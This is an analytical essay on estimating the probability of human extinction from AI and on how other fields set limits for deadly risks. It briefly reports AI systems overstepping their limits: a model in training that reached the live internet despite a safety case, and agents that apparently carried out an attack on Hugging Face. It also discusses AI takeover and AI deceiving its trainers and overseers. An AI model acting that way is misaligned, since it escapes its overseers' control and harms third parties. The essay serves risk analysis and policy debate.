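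The pessimist's figure for each barrier is only nine times the strong optimist's, but multiplying the figures together makes their final answers differ by a factor of 6,561. Estimating each barrier separately lets two people see which one they disagree about and which figure new evidence should change. For example, if a moderate optimist sees the past year's progress in AI and raises the chance that the technical plateau fails from 50% to 90%, their total rises from 6.25% to 11.25%.

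The philosophers argue that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI, keeping the total risk below 5% requires alignment or oversight to work in more than 75% of the remaining cases. They doubt that such confidence is justified. A ban requires the whole world to agree, but every country is tempted to defect. Competition for resources gives AI systems and people conflicting goals. Oversight has to keep working as AI improves, and even a short period in which safety falls behind could lead to extinction.

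These reasons depend heavily on the period being a few thousand years long. Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over that time, so a government can learn little from the 5% about the next decade. The paper also uses "destroyed" broadly, to cover extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. Rory Svarc objected that alignment is more promising than the paper allows. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubted that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They again relied on the long period, over which they think even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level disasters.

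The calculation also needs conditional probabilities, which are hard to judge. If alignment fails because an AI has deceived its trainers, the AI is also more likely to deceive its overseers, which would be a common-cause failure. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance of failing in general might have to raise that to 80% for cases where alignment has already failed. With the other three barriers at 50%, the total rises from 6.25% to 10%.

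Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether one barrier is enough. AI could gradually weaken economic, political and military systems until a shock brings them down together, much as years of shrinking reserves left banks vulnerable to a financial crisis. A technical plateau would not prevent this, because widespread use of AI could do the damage even without further advances. If humanity needed all four barriers to hold, the moderate optimist's inputs would give a 94% chance of disaster (1 − 0.5⁴). Vredenburgh does not propose this extreme case, but it shows how much the 6% estimate depends on the assumption that any one barrier is enough.

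A list of scenarios can also leave some out. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, tried to cover every route to catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. It put the risk from loss of control at about 6% and from all routes together at about 12%, so an analyst who considered only loss of control would have missed about half the risk in that model. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and ask how likely each one is, from uncertainty, where they may not know all the outcomes.

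Uncertainty about the inputs causes a further dispute. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates allowed each probability in the chain to range widely. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he found that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. The second statement can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the risk is 1% and a 10% chance it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. A government deciding whether to allow a project should use the 5.9%, because it does not know which of the two risks is the real one.

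### Models built from threat scenarios

Quantitative risk models apply the same idea in much more detail. Analysts describe a threat, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a power grid, and break it down into actors, attempts, stages and damage. They fill in the numbers from tests of the AI, records of past attacks and experts' estimates. The model gives an expected frequency or amount of harm, ideally with a range.

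An example with invented numbers shows how this can measure a safeguard. In it, twenty groups a year attempt a cyberattack, each with a 5% chance of success, so on average one attack a year succeeds. An AI model with no safeguards would raise each group's chance to 10%, which gives two expected successes a year. If the developer's safeguards stop half the groups from getting help, the expected number is 10 × 10% + 10 × 5%, or 1.5. The safeguards therefore cut the marginal risk from one extra successful attack a year to half of one. None of the other methods links a particular safeguard to a particular reduction in risk so directly.

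*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts on that study used fault trees, which start with a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also used event trees, which start with one fault and follow each safety system as it works or fails. A newer tool, the Bayesian network, represents which events depend on which others, so it can include a shared cause that simply multiplying probabilities would miss. Analysts can also use it to revise their estimates when new evidence arrives.

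Nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor fails. Jackson and colleagues think this is much harder for AI, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can make errors that look like correct answers. One adaptation for AI therefore reports broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them. Bayesian networks also need many parameters, which experts find hard to supply accurately. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the loss-of-control problem. They note that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. An extinction estimate from this kind of model would still depend on a few guesses about events that no one has seen.

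### Published estimates

The table below collects the main published figures. Except in the rows for groups, each is one person's or one team's estimate.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
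| 2022 | Specialists in the tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* | Existential catastrophe related to AGI | Assumes AGI by 2070 | About 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% |
| 2024 | Concerned specialists in Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
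| 2024 | Sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 2025 | Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Before September 2026 | Hinton | Extinction caused by AI | None given | 10–20% |
| 2026 | Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Within ten years | Over 10% |

Few of these figures concern extinction alone, and the periods they cover differ by a factor of ten. Converting them to yearly rates makes some gaps larger. At a constant rate, the superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years would be about 0.005% a year, roughly two hundred times lower than Hubinger's 1%.

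The difference between extinction and other bad outcomes also matters a great deal. Paul Christiano (2023), in *My views on "doom"*, distinguished dying from having a bad future, and thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without causing extinction. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most people at about 11%, so a takeover would have about an even chance of leaving most people alive. The 11% also includes outcomes in which some people survive. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that month that he expected humanity to lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

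### Which safeguards the figures assume

Hardly anyone who gives these estimates says which safeguards will be in place. Most of the estimates are probably forecasts of residual risk, averaged over what the person expects companies and governments to do. Two people could agree on how dangerous a treaty and a race would each be, and still give very different totals if one expects a treaty and the other a race.

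PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt, publishes a list of individuals' estimates. The entry for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, implies a figure of 40%, and a note beside it explains that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His estimate therefore already includes a good chance that the campaign succeeds. His estimate for a world without a pause must be higher, and someone would need that figure to judge what a pause is worth.

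Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave the clearest set of conditional estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He estimated the risk of an AI takeover under each plan, based on how much political will exists to deal with the danger. He added Plan E for a world with almost no political will.

| Plan | Political will | Chance of this much will | Risk of AI takeover |
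|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows about ten years of slower development | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government treats a lead in AI as a top security priority, which buys one to three years for safety | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of several months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | The leading company is not very concerned, but a small team inside it works on the problem with a little computing power | 45% | 45% |
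| E | Even that small effort is missing | 15% | 75% |

The risks average about 38% when weighted by the chances in the third column. That average alone doesn't show the tenfold range in risk, which depends on what people choose to do, or the large gap between Plans C and D, where the risk more than halves because one company takes the problem seriously. The most cautious plan leaves a 7% risk.

These are estimates of takeover risk, so they should not be read as estimates of extinction risk. Applying Christiano's rough proportion of one half would turn Plan A's 7% into a 3.5% chance that most people die, but Greenblatt did not make that calculation and might reject the proportion. The table also does not measure what each plan would achieve if someone imposed it on today's world. For example, governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening accident, and that world would differ from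 today's in other ways.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, also gives different estimates for different policies. His group proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China, also named Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with such an agreement, and thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions. His 15% and Greenblatt's 7% cover different outcomes, but both men expect considerable risk to remain under the strongest safeguards they think feasible.

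### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer might one day calculate a very small risk for a particular system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a bad model or an arithmetical mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

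P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calculation puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would not help. The developer would have to check the argument itself or find a second argument that does not share its assumptions.

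Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. For AI, 0.1% seems too low an estimate of the chance that a safety argument is flawed. OpenAI's safety case in September 2026 relied on the assumption that a model in training could not reach the live internet, but the model reached it.

The correction can also lower an estimate. If an argument gives a 66% chance of destruction but has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 2% (another invented figure), the corrected estimate is about 47%. Flaws matter most for very small estimates because those have so much room to rise.

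### Sceptics and replies

Many people who know AI well think extinction is very unlikely. Respondents to Field's survey wrote that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, and that the current approach does not lead to general AI. One compared forecasts of superintelligence to naively extrapolating Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, until it predicts transistors smaller than physics allows. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related argument that people will have many opportunities to notice trouble and intervene before a catastrophe.

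The rapid progress since then has weakened the argument that current methods lead nowhere. The argument that people could switch an AI off is stronger, but it depends on somebody knowing when to do so. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. But those agents were not trying to survive, so the incident is only modest evidence about a system that tries to avoid being stopped. Gowers argued in early 2025 that AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anyone. He now says that his earlier arguments have well-known replies, though he remains very unsure of the answer.

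I think the best reason for a low estimate is that extinction is hard to cause. An AI would have to kill people on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers, or destroy the conditions they need to live. A disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors. This is a reason to consider extinction less likely than takeover or catastrophe, and it helps explain why superforecasters' estimates are so low. The argument is weaker if an AI stays in power for centuries, because it would have time to kill the remaining survivors.

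Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), one that does not depend on the risk being low. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so they rely on subjective judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events that rare. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, and should prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

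*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed it, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. To the worry that anyone could block any project by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, it answers that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny.

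The reply is right that decisions cannot wait for good statistics, but that does not make a 10% estimate any more reliable. The Challenger engineers at least had physical evidence of damaged seals from earlier flights. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures with few drawbacks, such as better monitoring, which are worth having at almost any level of risk. It helps less with a choice that has serious drawbacks, such as a halt. Refusing to restrict development because the estimates are unreliable has the same practical effect as assuming that the risk is small, which the estimates do not support either.

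### What the forecasting record shows

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of about 2% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters, who also thought extinction less likely than the specialists did, were therefore further off on this question.

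Some of the most worried forecasters have done better. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" for 2021 to 2025 and says his team's *AI 2027* scenario correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's author is sympathetic to the team, and picking out successful predictions tells us less than scoring all of them. Still, anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

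Someone who predicts each new model's test scores perfectly could still be quite wrong about the later steps, in which capable systems turn against people, defeat every safeguard and leave no survivors. Surviving another decade would also do little to settle how large the risk is. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 1% a year, as Hubinger's figure implies, or 0.005% a year, as the superforecasters' figure implies. After those ten years, that person should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 47%.

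## How other fields set limits on deadly risks

Engineers and regulators had to decide how much deadly risk to allow long before anyone tried to estimate the risk from AI. They have set numerical limits for factories, aircraft and nuclear reactors, mostly for accidents that would kill between one person and a few thousand. Physicists have also had to decide, on a few occasions, whether to run an experiment that might conceivably destroy the world.

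### From existing risks to a choice among options

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used statistics to try to answer "how safe is safe enough?" In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", he assumed that a society finds a rough balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies by trial and error. If so, an analyst can infer what level of risk people accept by measuring the risks they already run.

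Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in dollars. People seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electric power. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit.

Starr said the aim was to describe this historical balance, not to recommend it. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. The method also works only if a society can make mistakes and correct them, so it can't be used to find out what risk of extinction people accept.

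Otway and Cohen note in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) that the other way to learn people's preferences is to survey them. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. But they agreed with Starr that more beneficial activities could carry more risk.

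In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option comes with some risk, cost and benefit. Suppose a town can choose between two power stations at the same price, one that will cause two deaths a year and one that will cause five (invented numbers). The town may reasonably choose the first. If someone then offers a third station that will cause one death a year and costs no more, two deaths a year are no longer acceptable, although the first station is as dangerous as before.

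On this view, the acceptable risk of extinction depends on the alternatives, so no single number can define it. A 1% risk might be justified if every alternative is worse, but indefensible if a five-year delay would cut it to 0.1%. Much therefore depends on who chooses the options to compare. A company that considers only releasing now or letting a rival release first will accept risks that it would reject if it also considered an international delay.

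Regulators still need rules they can apply to thousands of sites without reopening the debate each time, and many have settled on numerical limits.

### The British limits

The British system grew out of a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to debate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they will take it "pretty well as it is".

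HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the same approach to industry in general. It divides risks into three regions and gives approximate boundaries for the risk of death.

| One person's risk of death per year | Region | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
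| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Regulators usually ask for nothing more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. To compare the two, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. In an invented example, a new valve would prevent an average of 0.2 deaths over a plant's life. That benefit is worth £200,000, but the operator could not refuse to fit the valve merely because it cost £300,000, since the law deliberately favours safety.

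The upper limits rarely determine the outcome of a case. In 1999–2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers, and the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE says it set the limits with the hardest-to-control activities in mind and means them as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. Industry still uses them widely, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, object to how it uses them. A company that just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 must still take every further measure that is reasonably practicable.

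These limits are easy to apply to extinction, because an event that kills everyone gives each person the same risk of death. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in ten years, or about 1% a year, is a hundred times the limit for the public. The superforecasters' estimate works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, which falls in the tolerable region, where ALARP would still apply and could justify very large spending. A safeguard that lowered the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives a year in expectation, worth £8 billion at HSE's 2001 valuation.

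But ALARP is not enough by itself, because a developer with no practicable safeguards left to add would have met the duty no matter how large the remaining risk. The upper limit exists to prevent this. HSE adds that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". It also calls for stricter measures where the facts are uncertain and the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Where the benefits can't justify the risk, it calls for regulators to consider a ban.

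HSE's 1988 document says that the final judgement on such questions belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, and that they are entitled to the best technical advice.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators set risk targets for the aircraft rather than for individual passengers. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance allows a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

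The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from the accident record. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, not to crashes as a whole, which bad weather and pilots' mistakes can also cause.

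Nuclear regulators limit the risk to people nearby. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses the same two figures for the public as HSE, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. It also sets a target that the risk of an accident killing 100 or more people should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year at any one site.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals relative to the risks people already faced. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death from all other causes, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal is an added risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

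Deaths from reactor accidents are hard to predict, so American engineers mostly work to a substitute, which limits each reactor's chance of severe core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year. AI developers use capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds for a similar reason. Unlike AI developers, nuclear engineers can check their substitute against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Regulators learned from this record that some reactors were more dangerous than their designers had calculated.

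### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk applies equally to a thousand scattered deaths and a single disaster that kills a thousand people, so regulators who want to limit disasters use F-N curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a line across the graph, and a site whose curve rises above the line is too dangerous.

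Many such lines have the form

F(N) = C / N^a

where C sets the overall strictness and a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters.

As a reference point, HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The number comes from a decision about the refineries and chemical works on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE turned that decision into a general criterion.

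If the limit falls in proportion to deaths, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes 0.01/N a year for N deaths. For 8 billion deaths, that is about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch rule for hazardous installations is 0.001/N^2, which gives about 1.6 in 10^23 a year.

| People killed (N or more) | British point, extended in proportion to deaths | Dutch squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
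| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1.6 in 10^23 |

Every estimate of extinction risk from AI in the previous section is far above what either test allows. The superforecasters' estimate, one of the lowest, is about 40 million times the extended British limit.

Neither rule was made for extinction risk. HSE states that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The British line also starts from a single political decision about one island, and extending it to 8 billion deaths multiplies the death toll by 160 million. At that scale, the limit depends almost entirely on the exponent. The two rules differ by a factor of 100 for accidents that kill ten people and by a factor of 80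 billion for extinction. Experience with chemical plants cannot show which exponent is right for extinction.

The extended limits are also impossible to verify. A frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year means one event in a period more than fifty times the age of the universe. A developer could reach such a figure only by calculation, and the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the figure.

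The proportional line may be too strict for AI. Advanced AI might bring far greater benefits than the jobs and fuel that Canvey Island's residents got from the refineries, and Starr found that people accept more risk in return for greater benefits. The line may also be too lenient, because extinction would rule out every future generation and so is arguably much more than 160 million times as bad as an accident that kills 50 people.

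The extended British rule is therefore a legitimate test of consistency, but a regulator could not enforce it as a standard. Someone who would accept an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is applying a limit 80 million times looser than that rule. They may have good reasons for the difference, but they should explain them.

The British criterion can be applied to extinction without extending the line. F counts accidents that kill N people *or more*, so an event that kills 8 billion also counts as one that kills at least 50. An industrial site with an extinction risk above 1 in 5,000 a year would therefore break the criterion as HSE wrote it. Hubinger's 1% a year is about fifty times that limit, and the superforecasters' figure is a quarter of it. The comparison is loose because both estimates cover AI as a whole and not a single site, but it does not depend on the choice of exponent.

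### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told a small group at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion could spread the reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to inform Arthur Compton, a superior in the bomb project.

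Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski and others then studied the problem in more detail. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a 1946 report, completed the year after the first atomic bomb exploded, in which three of the project's scientists concluded that heated air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out. According to Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the scientists acknowledged at the end of the report that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

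The story that Compton set a numerical limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

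Bethe rejected the story. In a reply to a scientist who had repeated the figure in 1975, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent agrees that nothing in the 1946 report could have led to such a figure. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and that he thought three in a million was about the highest risk the war effort could justify.

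There is thus only weak evidence that anyone used a limit of three in a million to decide on the test. The number has also changed in retelling. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

In a study of the atomic bomb's development, Ord (2022) credits the scientists for checking at all but criticises how they did it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. Ord suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently and a "red team" could have made the strongest case for stopping. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

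Later events gave some support to this criticism. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists from Los Alamos expected an explosion of 5 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, but it did, making the explosion about three times as large. Ord argues that a calculation on which humanity's survival depends should have less than a 1% chance of a major error, and yet some of the world's best physicists made a major error on a problem they had studied for longer and understood better than the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe's answer to that question was correct, but that does not mean the procedure was reliable enough.

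### Particle colliders

Physicists at Berkeley faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they planned to collide heavy atomic nuclei in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Theorists had speculated that the collisions might create a dense new form of matter that would grow by absorbing ordinary matter, possibly consuming the earth within seconds. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, found that a committee met privately and wrote a one-page report in May 1979, about five years after experiments with lighter nuclei had begun. The laboratory then went ahead. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for the report, the staff found no record of it.

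Concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, was more public. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in a magazine that the collider might in theory produce a strangelet, a lump of "strange" quark matter that could convert everything it touched. Wilczek called a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Within months they reported that there was no reason to delay the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, the competing European laboratory.

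Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, they carried a negative charge, and the collider could make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

The reviewers also cited the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The reviewers estimated that iron nuclei have struck other iron nuclei there about 10^28 times at energies comparable to those of an earlier accelerator, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. This argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones closely enough. The reviewers admitted that someone could avoid the conclusion by assuming, for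 example, that only gold nuclei at RHIC's energies make strangelets, but they found such assumptions far-fetched.

Another worry was that a collision might make empty space decay into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. From this they put the risk from RHIC below 2 in 10^36, which would satisfy even the Dutch rule. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected in 2005 that arguments from our own survival give a false sense of security, because people can only observe a universe where the catastrophe hasn't reached them. They used the ages of planets to avoid this bias and concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet like ours less than once in a billion years, a much weaker limit than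 the 10^47 harmless collisions had seemed to provide.

Kent criticized what the physicists were willing to call safe. A separate group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, calculated from the rate of supernovae that the chance of a strangelet disaster over RHIC's ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argues that nobody should have found the bound reassuring by itself, because nobody would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called this multiplication "absurd". Some of the bounds in the first version of the Brookhaven review were higher. The review described one of about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase and declined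 to say what risk would be acceptable.

Kent worked out a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. That allows about 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an extinction that would kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year, roughly a thousand times stricter than the extended Canvey Island figure. If future people count equally, and humanity might otherwise last a billion years at its present size, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

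People involved in the decision at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity hits the earth perhaps once in a billion years, so on this view an experiment with a smaller yearly risk adds little to the danger we already face. Kent replies that one danger doesn't excuse another. An industry could not justify killing 10,000 bystanders a year by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

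The most serious objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits of the research. Kent partly accepts this. A large enough benefit could justify a non-negligible risk, but someone would have to make that case openly. RHIC's defenders had instead told the public that there was no risk worth weighing.

Kent's figures rest on the physicists' numbers, which were upper bounds on the risk, whereas forecasts of extinction from AI are estimates of the risk itself. The Moon's survival under cosmic rays shows that the physicists' risk was below some level, and it may well have been zero. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence, and no established theory that rules the disaster out. The physicists had a much stronger argument for safety than any AI developer has now, and Kent still found their standard of proof too low.

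Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and having experts with no stake in the experiment help decide whether it meets them. The judge Richard Posner, whose recommendations Kapusta discusses, wanted a federal board to review such risks. The Brookhaven laboratory chose the reviewers for the experiment it wanted to run, and those reviewers had no agreed limit to apply.

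## Fixed limits proposed for AI, and the question of consent

The physicists who reviewed the colliders had no agreed limit to apply, and most AI developers have none either. A few researchers have proposed limits, either as a number or as a list of things that no AI system may do. None of these proposals settles who has the right to accept the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf.

### Russell's limit

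The best-known proposed limit comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people need confidence that extinction risk is no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on". He thought humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

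Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade, or about 1% a year, is a million times higher than that. Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 5,000 times higher.

Russell has also derived the figure from nuclear safety. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts with an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. He says the acceptable risk of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes today's AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples correspond to an AI risk of 0.1% a year, so he may have spread a 10% risk over a century rather than a decade.

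Neither derivation is exact. The "asteroid test" that physicists discussed for the colliders assumed one extinction-sized impact in a billion years, which would make Russell's limit ten times too loose. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago, which fits his figure better. Humanity's survival can't show which rate is right, because our species is roughly 300,000 years old and would have had a 5% chance of lasting that long even with a natural risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

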